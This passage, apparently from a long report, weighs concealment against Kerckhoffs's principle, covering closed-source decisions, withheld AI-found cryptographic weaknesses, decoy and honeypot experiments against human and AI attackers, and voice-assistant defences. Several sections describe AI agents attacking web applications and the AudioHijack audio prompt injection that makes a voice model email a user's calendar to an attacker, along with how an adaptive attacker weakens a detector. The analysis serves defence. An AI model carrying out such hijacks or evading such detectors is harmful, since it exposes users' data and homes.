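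An agent learns more slowly from probing a live server than from examining a local copy of the software, because it may see only a refusal or an error message and the company can limit the number of requests. Discourse says that AI systems can find flaws both in binaries and in services they can only query. The tests confirm this for binaries, but Discourse gives no figures for services.

An agent can study a voice assistant's phone app, the speaker's built-in software and the wake-word detector for as long as the agent's owner likes, but it can't do that with a speech recogniser on the server or the code that decides which tools the assistant may use.

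### Projects that closed their code

In April 2026, the scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing the source code of its main product after five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet compares publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He writes that finding a flaw used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can point an AI at the code. The company had tried several AI scanners, and each reported different flaws, so it couldn't tell when its code was secure. It released a separate version for hobbyists and hopes to reopen the main product one day.

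Pumfleet's main example is a 27-year-old bug that AI found in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its careful security. Provos wrote the bug himself in 1998, reviewed the code and forgot about it. Public review missed the flaw all that time, which is evidence against the idea that enough readers will find every bug. But the AI found it by reading the open code, and the developers could have used AI the same way at any time.

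Discourse replied that it would keep its code open. Its latest monthly release had fixed 50 security issues that its team found with GPT-5.4. An agent checks hundreds of parts of the program one at a time and must demonstrate each suspected flaw on a working copy before a person looks at it. A full scan costs about $2,000 at list price, or roughly $50 through a subscription. Discourse argues that closing the code still leaves attackers plenty to study and shuts out most of the people who could help.

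Those 50 fixes are weaker evidence for openness than Discourse suggests, because its own staff ran the scans, and Cal.com's staff can scan closed code the same way. Anderson's answer to companies that tested their own hidden code was that staff time was scarce, but a $50 scan weakens that answer considerably. Openness still brings in outsiders, and Discourse says hundreds of them have contributed security fixes. Cheap scans help outsiders too, so it is hard to say whether they help staff or outsiders more.

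Closing code also does little to protect the parts that people have already copied. Cal.com says it has rewritten major parts of its product, including how users log in, and only those parts are secret. Discourse suspects that companies that close their code are often more worried about competitors than about security. Swire's theory of disclosure also treats these as separate motives.

England's health service made a similar move. Open Source For You's *Open Source Policy Reversal At NHS England Amid AI Driven Security Push* reports that all the service's code repositories would be private by default from 11 May 2026, with exceptions only for an "explicit and exceptional need". A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed new AI models. Eden (2026), a former government technology adviser, published a leaked message in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source*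 that named Mythos as a reason. He thought the decision betrayed a long-standing commitment to publish taxpayer-funded code.

The Government Digital Service, which advises British public bodies on technology, soon published opposing guidance. The passage quoted by Willison (2026) recommends keeping code open by default and closing it "sparingly and deliberately". It warns that making everything private adds costs and reduces reuse and scrutiny. An agency following that guidance could still hide one repository while it fixes a known flaw.

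### Temporary secrecy

Keeping a flaw secret during a repair is different from relying on a hidden design, because the secrecy is meant to be temporary. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm in the statement and are withholding their methods. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

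Cryptographers had published the affected designs long ago, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, so only the weaknesses were secret. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, other researchers can find them too, and two companies already had. From the announcement, everyone else learned that the weaknesses existed, as with Madhavapeddy's rumour, although a new mathematical attack is far harder to work out than a familiar bug in a web library.

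A delay of this kind helps only if a repair is under way, and in this case one is. NIST has already published post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say these don't share the weaknesses. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. This repair also reveals much less than a software update does. Its designers finished it before anyone found the new weaknesses, so comparing the old and new methods doesn't show where those weaknesses are.

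The delay also needs an end date, because the chance that someone else has found the weakness grows every month. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of discovery is 5% each month. The total chance would reach about 30% by the middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems. It would reach about 92% by the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems. The secret would be fairly likely to last until the companies finish, but unlikely to last until everyone else does. Secrecy also can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later.

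Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so delaying publication would have protected nobody. At the time, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at breaking cryptography at an ideal moment, because the switch to new methods had already begun.

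Saying so little in December also caused confusion. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant encryption without explaining what the new discoveries were. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the warning to papers that Anthropic had published that week on possible long-term weaknesses in the post-quantum standards. Until Britain's cybersecurity agency said the next day that the discovery was separate from those weaknesses, a reader could reasonably have thought that the flaw was in the standards the US government was telling people to adopt. The companies confirmed on 5 December that it was separate. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

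## Experiments with decoys and changing configurations

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld what they had found. A defender can also hide things more actively, by planting false targets, which security researchers call decoys, among the real ones or by changing details so often that what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. The honeypots that may have inflated the counts of exposed AI servers are one kind of decoy.

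### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested decoys on 139 professional red-teamers, whom organisations pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking their own copy of the same simulated network of 50 computers. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues analysed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), excluding 16, mostly because of technical problems or a late start.

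For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real computers did, but every attack on them failed. The researchers also told about half the participants that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any, which produced four groups.

The team recorded keystrokes, network traffic, screens and written reports. Their measures included how many successful attacks each person reported and how often a detection program, run on the recorded traffic, spotted an attempt to use EternalBlue. This is a well-known Windows flaw the team had left open on several machines.

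| Group | People | Successful attacks reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Decoys slowed the attackers and made them easier to detect. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Of the commands that included a target's address, 52% were aimed at a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so random choice would have produced about the same result, and the attackers apparently couldn't tell decoys from real machines. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

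Telling participants about the deception didn't protect them from it. Those who knew set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who didn't, and aimed a popular attack tool at twice as many decoys. Some seem to have gone looking for the deception. Only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the other group, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues took this as a sign that they had made less progress, not that they were avoiding decoys. Warning participants about deception when there were no decoys had no statistically significant effect.

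The differences between the told and untold groups are less certain than the effect of the decoys. The paper tests many measures and leaves out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, and several of its significant results only just pass the usual threshold. Participants also had only a day, while over half of them said that a typical job takes a week or more. With more time, they might have wondered why none of their attacks worked on half the network. But *The Moonraker Study* (2020), a second controlled experiment, also found that deception stopped people from completing a data theft.

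### Decoys and Kerckhoffs's principle

An attacker who knows that a network has decoys still has to identify them. Decoys can therefore satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defender can admit to using them and keep only the list of decoys secret. Like a key, the list can differ between networks, and the defender can change it after a leak.

The protection from keeping the list of decoys secret depends on whether a reliable test for decoys exists. Guessing the whole list at once is hard, because there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 decoys from 100 machines, equivalent to 96 bits. But an attacker with a reliable test could check the machines one by one and have the whole list after 100 tests. A cryptographic key normally can't be found piece by piece like this, because a partly correct guess gives no sign that part of it is right. Tularosa's participants were told one vague sentence,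 much less than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an attacker knows.

### AI agents that met decoys

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that the first honeypots aimed at AI attackers appeared in late 2024 and contained prompt injections meant to make an agent reveal or sabotage itself. Later experiments used more ordinary decoys, with mixed results.

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a web service that held synthetic records and deliberately included a page that leaked the real access key. In two exploratory runs with decoys beside the leak, a small AI model ignored all the decoys, read the key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi then tested another small model 20 times under each of three conditions.

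| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented all the thefts, so the fake key was useful only for detecting attempts. Honest users had no reason to touch it, so the system could treat any use of it as an attack. In a separate trial, however, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key used the fake one and lost its access. A company that planted a fake tool in a voice agent to catch hijackers might get similar false alarms.

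Decoys can keep an attacking agent busy as well as detect it. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let four AI models attack 15 vulnerable web applications, with three tries at each. Their own system, AgentSnare, generates new files and accounts as the agent explores, and stores them so that later answers stay consistent.

| Defence | Applications broken into, out of 60 model–application pairs | Share of the agent's actions spent on the decoy |
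|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 13 fixed decoys and traps | 29 | – |
| Cowrie, a scripted honeypot | 19 | 16% |
| HoneyLLMd, which adapts its replies | 13 | 28% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 50% |

The fixed decoys achieved nothing. Agents ignored some because they were irrelevant to what the agent was trying at the time, and dropped others after a check or two. AgentSnare did far better, even though the real applications stayed vulnerable and reachable throughout. However, agents were limited to 200 actions, and one with more time could still go back to the real target.

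Fixed decoys worked much better when touching one cut the visitor off from the real application. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model read each application's source code and planned decoys for it. Once a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a spot the model had marked as risky, a router sent all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets. Break-ins by Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 26 of 40 applications to 5. Break-ins by ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using by August 2026, fell from 20 of 40 to none, though nine of the 40 applications had no valid run with the defence. On 20 new applications they fell from 15 to none.

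The router typically identified ARTEX within six requests, or less than half a minute. Across both sets of applications, 26 of ARTEX's attacks then succeeded against the copy. But Roh and colleagues didn't test whether blocking the attacker at that point would have protected the real application just as well. They also gave the attacker its own entry point, so the router could always match requests to their source, whereas a real attacker could change address and start again.

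All the agents had instructions to distrust convenient shortcuts, but they differed a lot in whether they recognised the decoys. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys. ARTEX reported one as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those reports it correctly called something else a decoy. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, says, based on 10,962 decisions by 21 models, that AI attackers fall for deception more often than people do.

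### Agents that know the signs

Specific knowledge helped AI agents detect honeypots, whereas a vague warning had not helped Tularosa's participants. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave three AI models the same scanning tools and the same mix of honeypots and one real service. With an ordinary prompt, the models identified 19% of the honeypots. With a prompt that explained the known signs of a honeypot, they identified 97% and mislabelled the real service as a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

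Both groups had seen nearly the same evidence. Some models with the ordinary prompt noticed signs such as a login that accepted nonsense passwords, but they usually didn't conclude that the system was a honeypot. All three honeypots in the test were open-source programs with published weaknesses, so the result may not apply to custom-built ones. Standard honeypots are still at risk, since an attacker can paste the list of signs into a prompt. Cordeiro and colleagues also found a way to freeze one honeypot without leaving a trace in its log, so a decoy can add to a system's attack surface.

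In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent's detector caught four of eight honeypots before connecting and rejected none of the 12 real machines. A second check, run after the agent got in, caught the other four and cut the money wasted on each honeypot by 92%. That check was unrealistically easy, because it tested whether the machine could contact an outside computer, and the researchers had allowed only the real machines to do so.

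Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, an attacker that expects deception. Rouxii broke into three of the 15 applications when they had no defence and none when they were protected by AgentSnare. But Rouxii looks for signs of known honeypots, and AgentSnare was new. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, AgentSnare should face a harder test against an attacker who has studied it.

### Settings that change every hour

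In moving-target defence, a defender keeps changing the true information instead of planting false information. Suppose a service listens on a secret port, an attacker needs ten hours on average to find it, and the owner picks a new port every hour. The number of searches that finish before the port changes depends on how search times vary around that average.

The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, which means that the attacker is equally likely to succeed in any minute, however long the search has already taken. The share of attempts that finish within an hour is then

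1 − e^(−1/10) ≈ 9.5%

This protects less than it appears to, because the attacker can try again after each change. Under this assumption, earlier failures don't bring success any closer, so a change destroys no progress and the first success still takes ten hours on average. The owner gains only after the attacker finds the port, because it changes again about 30 minutes later on average. If the attack itself takes 30 minutes, only the 4.9% of attackers who find the port in the first half-hour can finish it.

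The results are very different for other kinds of search. The table assumes that each change wipes out all the attacker's work and that the attacker immediately starts again.

| Kind of search, averaging ten hours | Finished within one hour | Average time to first success with hourly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing (exponential) | 9.5% | 10 hours |
| Going through a list without repeats (uniform, 0 to 20 hours) | 5% | 19.5 hours |
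| Long analysis (normal, standard deviation 2 hours) | 3 in a million | Over 30 years |

Real systems rarely achieve the result in the last row. Most of a long analysis goes into learning how the software works, and a new port number doesn't change that. Someone who has found where a program stores the port can look up the next one in seconds. AI agents also shorten the search. If an agent cuts the average to one hour, 63% of attempts finish in time under the exponential assumption.

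The owner's customers also need to know the new port every hour. Their software could calculate it from the time and a shared secret, but that secret would then be a key, and the owner might as well use it to check who is connecting.

The easiest details of a voice agent to change are its system prompt and the names of its tools. Changing the prompt every hour would be too slow, because an adaptive attacker has extracted planted secrets within ten rounds of conversation. A maker could give the tools new random names for each session, which should stop a recording prepared in advance to call a tool by name. Random names wouldn't stop a recording that describes the action in ordinary words and lets the model choose the tool.

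### Why weights are hard to change and random inputs are easy to average

Protecting a model's weights by changing them frequently would be expensive. Even the fairly small DeepSpeech recogniser took about two days to train, so producing new weights every hour would keep about 48 sets of hardware running constantly. The company would also have to test each version and, if the model runs on customers' devices, send it to every customer.

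An engineer can easily rearrange a neural network's weights by reordering its units, but the network still gives the same answer to every input, so adversarial examples still work. To change which inputs fool the model, the company has to retrain it. Even that may not be enough if it starts from the same public model, as the experiments on shared pretraining showed. The company could train a few models beforehand and switch between them, but an attacker could then look for one input that fools them all.

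Changing the input at random takes much less work. Suppose the toy wake-word detector drops a random half of its 1,000 input numbers each time and doubles the rest, which keeps the average score the same. The recording still scores about 0.45 and needs 0.60. An attacker with a copy of the detector runs it once, sees which 500 numbers it used, and shifts each of them by 0.01. The next time, the detector uses a different half, which includes only about 250 of the shifted numbers. The score rises by 250 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.10, to about 0.55, and the attack usually fails.

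The attacker can respond by running the copy ten times and averaging the results. The chance that the detector ignores a particular number all ten times is 1 in 1,024, so the attacker learns the direction of about 999 of the 1,000 weights. The attacker then doesn't need to predict which half of the numbers the detector will pick, because shifting all of them raises the score by 500 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.20 either way. That is usually enough to wake the detector.

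Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging to defeat the image classifier that resized and padded its inputs at random. Like good keys, the random choices were secret and new every time, but the attackers didn't need to know them because one altered image could fool the classifier under nearly all of them. Averaging is useless against a key such as a password because no single password opens nearly every account.

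## Trials of the protections that should stand behind concealment

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a voice assistant has to stay secure even after attackers learn how it works. Its maker can filter out ultrasound, check for live speech or the owner's voice, ask for a PIN, or limit what the assistant may do. Researchers have tested most of these protections, but seldom against an attacker who knew about them.

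### Keeping ultrasound and lasers out

*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) describes a small 3D-printed resin cover that fits over the microphone of a phone or smart speaker to block ultrasonic commands. The cover needs no power and no change to the device.

The resin contains tiny cavities that each absorb sound near the frequency

f = v / (4(h + r))

where v is the speed of sound, h is the depth of the cavity and r is the radius of its neck. To absorb 25 kHz, the depth and radius have to add up to about 3.4 mm. One cavity covers a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so it would take about 13 to cover the range from 16 to 40 kHz. But cavities 0.1 mm apart influence each other, which widens the band enough for three to do the job. A coiled passage also amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz. This spoils adversarial examples but leaves ordinary commands recognisable. The resin is opaque, so it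 blocks lasers too.

The team tried the cover on nine devices, with 30 attempts for each attack.

| Attack | Distance | Attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of ultrasonic command | The attack's usual range | 100% |
| Three kinds of ultrasonic command | 0.5 m | Over 93% |
| Five kinds of adversarial recording | The attack's usual range | 100% |
| Five kinds of adversarial recording | 0.1 m | Over 97% |

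The devices still recognised every ordinary command, including "Open the door", from 20 volunteers and a synthetic voice.

The perfect scores don't establish that the cover stops every attack, because a cover that let one in ten through would still stop 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. For lasers, the team measured only whether light passed through the resin and didn't try to send a command. None of the ultrasonic attacks they tested was sent through a table. Yan and colleagues' tabletop vibrations got past a blocked microphone opening, so a resin cover may not stop them.

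No attacker in these trials had adapted to the cover. Ning and colleagues concede that the cover works on fixed frequency bands and would not stop an attack that changes frequency. The phone version measures 40 by 25 by 15 mm, and a smart speaker needs one cover for each microphone. The cover may also disable features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition.

Liu and colleagues, who improved the attack through tabletops, also built a defence that needs no extra hardware. The phone's own loudspeaker constantly plays a faint noise at about 18 kHz, which the microphone's filter normally removes. But if an ultrasonic command arrives on a 21 kHz carrier, the squared term in the microphone's response multiplies the two sounds, and a copy of the noise appears around 3 kHz, within the frequency range of the speech. The team designed the noise to make a speech recogniser get more than 70%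 of the characters wrong, whenever the attack starts and whichever carrier it uses.

At a distance of 50 cm, the defence blocked over 98% of attempts with each of three ultrasonic attacks. The phones still woke for ordinary spoken commands, even during an attack. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, a device hidden under a table has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 35 tries. The team didn't test an attacker who knew about the noise and could design a command around it.

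This defence uses battery power, and some people may hear the noise because 18 kHz is just inside the range of human hearing. It also doesn't work alongside a MetaGuardian cover, which would filter out the protective noise along with the attack.

### Telling a person from a loudspeaker

Neither defence stops a recording played at normal speech frequencies. Makers can try to catch these recordings with liveness detection, which checks whether a sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses the several microphones already built into many smart speakers. Sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, which gives clues about its source. Other systems detect vibrations in the person's throat with radar or a microphone worn on the neck. Ning and colleagues report success rates above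 90% for these systems, but few people would wear a throat microphone for everyday voice commands.

A detector that works in the laboratory may fail in someone's kitchen. *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025) calls unfamiliar environments one of the hardest problems in the field. It reports only one known collection of real replayed speech recorded with several microphone arrays, covering four environments. Differences between devices can also cause failures. Ning and colleagues recorded the same command on several phones and found that one feature used by an earlier ultrasound detector varied by 81%, so the detector accepted the attack as ordinary speech on some phones.

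Some disabled people use a synthetic voice to control their devices. Esposito (2023), in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, found that existing checks against fake speech would reject all such voices. He proposes letting owners choose how much artificial speech to accept. One setting blocks only commands that come from the device's own loudspeaker. This would stop the attack that made an Echo issue commands to itself, but the device would still accept a cloned voice played from a burglar's phone.

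Even a perfect liveness detector would accept a command that a burglar speaks in person. Bispham mentions a case in which someone opened a house door from outside by shouting a command to Siri.

### Checking whose voice it is

Speaker verification, which checks for the owner's voice, should stop a stranger who shouts. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested it against three free voice-cloning programs. They trained each program on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers and set the verification model to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors.

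| Cloning program | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real voice |
|---|---|---|
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |

Two real recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so a stricter threshold would soon start to reject the owner.

These rates may not apply to Siri or Alexa, because the team trained its own verification model from a published design. Attackers may also have less than 20 minutes of the owner's speech. However, GPT-SoVITS can work with as little as 30 seconds, and Liu and colleagues' tabletop attack needed even less.

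The US government no longer accepts voice as proof of identity for its online services. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) allows some biometric checks, such as fingerprints, but only together with a physical device. It prohibits voice checks: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The other checks may accept at most one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate the owner, the same rate that Hong and colleagues used. They should also accept fewer than 7% of deliberate fakes. The acceptance rate for the cloned voices was 6 to 12 times that limit. The rules don't cover smart speakers at home, but a front door arguably needs as much protection as an online tax account.

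A maker could add a detector for synthetic speech. The best one that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three programs it had trained on, meaning that it rejected 0.83% of real speech when set to accept 0.83% of fakes. On speech from eight newer programs, the rate rose to 24.84%. At that rate, the detector would reject about five of the 20 commands an owner might give in a day.

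Background noise raised the error rate to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%. New cloning programs are a harder problem, because they appear every month and retraining the detector can take much longer. Hiding the detector's design doesn't help much here, since an attacker can beat it just by happening to choose a program that its training didn't include. If the voice check and the detector made their mistakes independently, about 21% of the best clones would get past both (0.827 × 0.248).

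### Detecting a hijacked recording

None of these checks helps against AudioHijack, because the request comes from the owner and the attack is in the recording. Chen and colleagues tried several other defences against it.

| Defence | Result | Did the attacker know? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model in its prompt, with examples | Success fell by less than 7 points for most kinds of misbehaviour | No |
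| Ask the model to check its own answer | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings | No |
| Mask part of the recording and measure how the output changes | Equal error rate of 21% to 36% | No |
| Distort the recording and measure how the output changes | Little better than chance | No |
| Measure the model's attention | Caught 93%, and 98% of alarms were correct | No |
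| Measure the model's attention | Caught 69%, and 90% of alarms were correct | Yes |

A language model's attention weights determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. A hijacked recording works by drawing attention away from the user's request to itself, so an unusual balance between the two reveals the attack. An attacker who knows this can make the recording draw less attention. When Chen and colleagues did so, the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

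Suppose an attack normally works 80% of the time and the detector catches working and failing attacks equally often. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector then succeeds about 6% of the time (0.80 × 0.07), and one who adapts to it succeeds about 22% of the time (0.70 × 0.31). Secrecy therefore helps, but the detector still catches about two-thirds of attacks after a leak. MELON, the secret check described earlier, lost about four-fifths of its protection. This comparison may overstate the attention detector's advantage, because the adaptive attack changed only one setting and a persistent attacker could try many more.

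False alarms are a bigger problem in daily use than they were in the test. If half the test recordings were harmless, the detector raised a false alarm on about 1.9% of the harmless ones when the attacker didn't adapt. At that rate, if one recording in 1,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught. A maker could hardly let the detector delete files with so many false alarms, but could ask the user for confirmation when it raises one.

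### Confirmations, PINs and locked devices

Asking the user for confirmation gave some protection even when no firm rule required it. In one AudioHijack test, the altered recording contained instructions to look up the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. The attack worked 95% of the time on one open model and 83% on another, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user before sending the email. Nothing forced Voxtral-Mini to ask, so an attacker might find a way to stop it from asking. It would be more reliable to require confirmation in ordinary code, which is how OWASP recommends handling other checks.

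The confirmation also has to arrive by a different route from the command. Anyone who can play "unlock the front door" through a loudspeaker can play "yes" a few seconds later. A spoken PIN is only slightly better. Esposito points out that anyone within earshot can learn it, and that a recording of it works because the PIN is the same every time.

Typing the PIN on a phone avoids both problems. NIST requires at least four characters, recommends six, and allows no more than ten wrong guesses in a row. With ten guesses, an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN, and a one in 100,000 chance if it has six digits. The smart lock that Sugawara and colleagues opened had no limit on wrong guesses. People often choose PINs that are easy to guess, so NIST recommends blocking common ones such as 123456.

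NIST also requires some logins to show intent, which means the user must do something explicit, such as pressing a button. Showing a face to a phone's camera doesn't necessarily count, because the camera may capture the face whether or not the user means to log in. The requirement suits voice assistants well, since the same could be said of a microphone that listens all day.

A phone can also refuse risky commands until its owner unlocks it. This protects a locked phone left on a table, but not one already unlocked. NIST therefore normally requires the user to enter the login PIN separately from unlocking the phone, although both PINs may be the same. A lock also has to cover every way into the device. Bispham cites researchers who used voice commands to Cortana, Microsoft's assistant, to get past the lock screen on a Windows computer. Smart speakers generally have no lock screen. A strict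 rule takes away hands-free control, which matters most to drivers and people who can't easily hold a phone.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

Narrow permissions can make a hijack less harmful, though they don't prevent it. The calendar attack needed one tool that could read the calendar and another that could email anyone. If the assistant could email only people in the owner's contacts, the worst result would be one of those contacts receiving the calendar. However, the owner would have to add someone new, such as a plumber, to the contacts before the assistant could email them.

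According to MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (2017), limiting permissions also forces attackers to concentrate on fewer targets, which the defender can then watch more closely. Chen and colleagues didn't test AudioHijack against narrower permissions, so nobody knows how much such limits would have reduced the damage in their experiments.

Permissions can't distinguish a good use of an action from a bad one. Unlocking the door is the same action whether the owner or a burglar asks for it. A maker could let the assistant lock the door but not unlock it, which is safe but gives up the unlocking feature. Keeping that feature requires another check.

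### Three designs for a front door

Suppose a burglar wants a smart speaker to unlock the front door and knows everything about the speaker's design, including the weights of its speech recogniser, but not the owner's PIN. For the table, suppose also that the burglar's sound reaches the microphone and the recogniser understands it.

| Design | What the burglar still needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
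| Secret recogniser only | Nothing | Close to 100% |
| Secret recogniser and voice check | A clone of the owner's voice | 43% to 83% per recording |
| Secret recogniser, voice check and a PIN on the owner's phone | A clone, the owner's phone and the PIN | 0.04% to 0.08% with the stolen phone and ten guesses |

If a voice system's only protection is a secret recogniser, a burglar can control it by speaking an ordinary command through the letterbox. Like the ultrasonic and laser attacks, this works whether or not the recogniser's weights have leaked.

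The voice check would stop a passer-by, because passing it requires finding recordings of the owner and making a clone. But the owner's voice isn't a secret, and a burglar who prepares can make another clone if one fails.

The PIN makes by far the largest difference. If the voice check works as it did for Hong and colleagues, the burglar's chance of success is between about 0.043% and 0.083%. Removing the voice check would raise it only to 0.1%, and publishing the recogniser's weights wouldn't change it. Without the phone, the burglar can't start guessing. A command hidden in music would also make a request appear on the owner's phone, so it wouldn't stay hidden for long.

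These figures hold only if the lock itself checks for approval. If the speaker does the checking, an undocumented test command could bypass it, as in the earlier example. A safer lock opens only when it receives a message signed with a cryptographic key that the phone releases after the owner enters the PIN, so knowing every command the speaker accepts would not help the burglar.

The owner's habits may matter more than the length of the PIN. If the owner, while busy with something else, approved one unexpected request in 50 (an invented figure), a burglar with a good clone would succeed 1.7% of the time without stealing the phone, about 20 times as often as by guessing the PIN. Typing a PIN may make people pause longer than a single tap would, but it is less convenient. An owner with both arms full of shopping has to put it down and take out the phone, and could then as easily unlock the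 door from an app.

### What official guidance says about concealment

NIST's 2008 guide to server security advises against letting a system's security depend on keeping its implementation secret, but other NIST guidance recommends some kinds of concealment. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* lists 14 techniques for keeping a system working under attack. One is deception, which it defines as "Mislead, confuse, hide critical assets from, or expose covertly tainted assets to the adversary." Deception includes obscuring information and planting false information, as with the decoys in the previous section. Another is unpredictability, which it defines as "Make changes randomly or unpredictably."

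Deception and unpredictability are the only two of NIST's 14 techniques that work solely against attackers. The other 12, such as keeping backups, also help with accidents. NIST says unpredictability "is always applied in conjunction with some other technique". For example, engineers might move a likely target at random times, where the move is one technique and the random timing is the unpredictability. NIST sets no such condition for deception, but it expects engineers to combine techniques and weigh the conflicts between them.

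In its 2017 design principles, MITRE similarly argues for hiding information, saying that controlling what attackers can discover or use "increases the effort needed by an adversary". It suggests measuring the effect in time, such as how long an outsider needs to find out whether a system answers a certain kind of query. This is compatible with the entry on reliance on obscurity in MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. Hiding a door command may delay a burglar by a week, which is useful if the lock also needs a PIN but dangerous otherwise.

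AI-specific guidance, such as OWASP's advice on system prompts and NIST's on adaptive attacks, focuses more on what happens after a leak. By NIST's standard, most of the trials in this section are incomplete, because only the attention detector was tested against an attacker who had adapted to it.

MITRE also recommends several layers of defence, but warns that differences between components can be "more apparent than real" if they share an underlying part. In the front-door example, the speech recogniser and the voice check use the same microphone, so a single good recording can satisfy both. The PIN reaches the lock through a different device.
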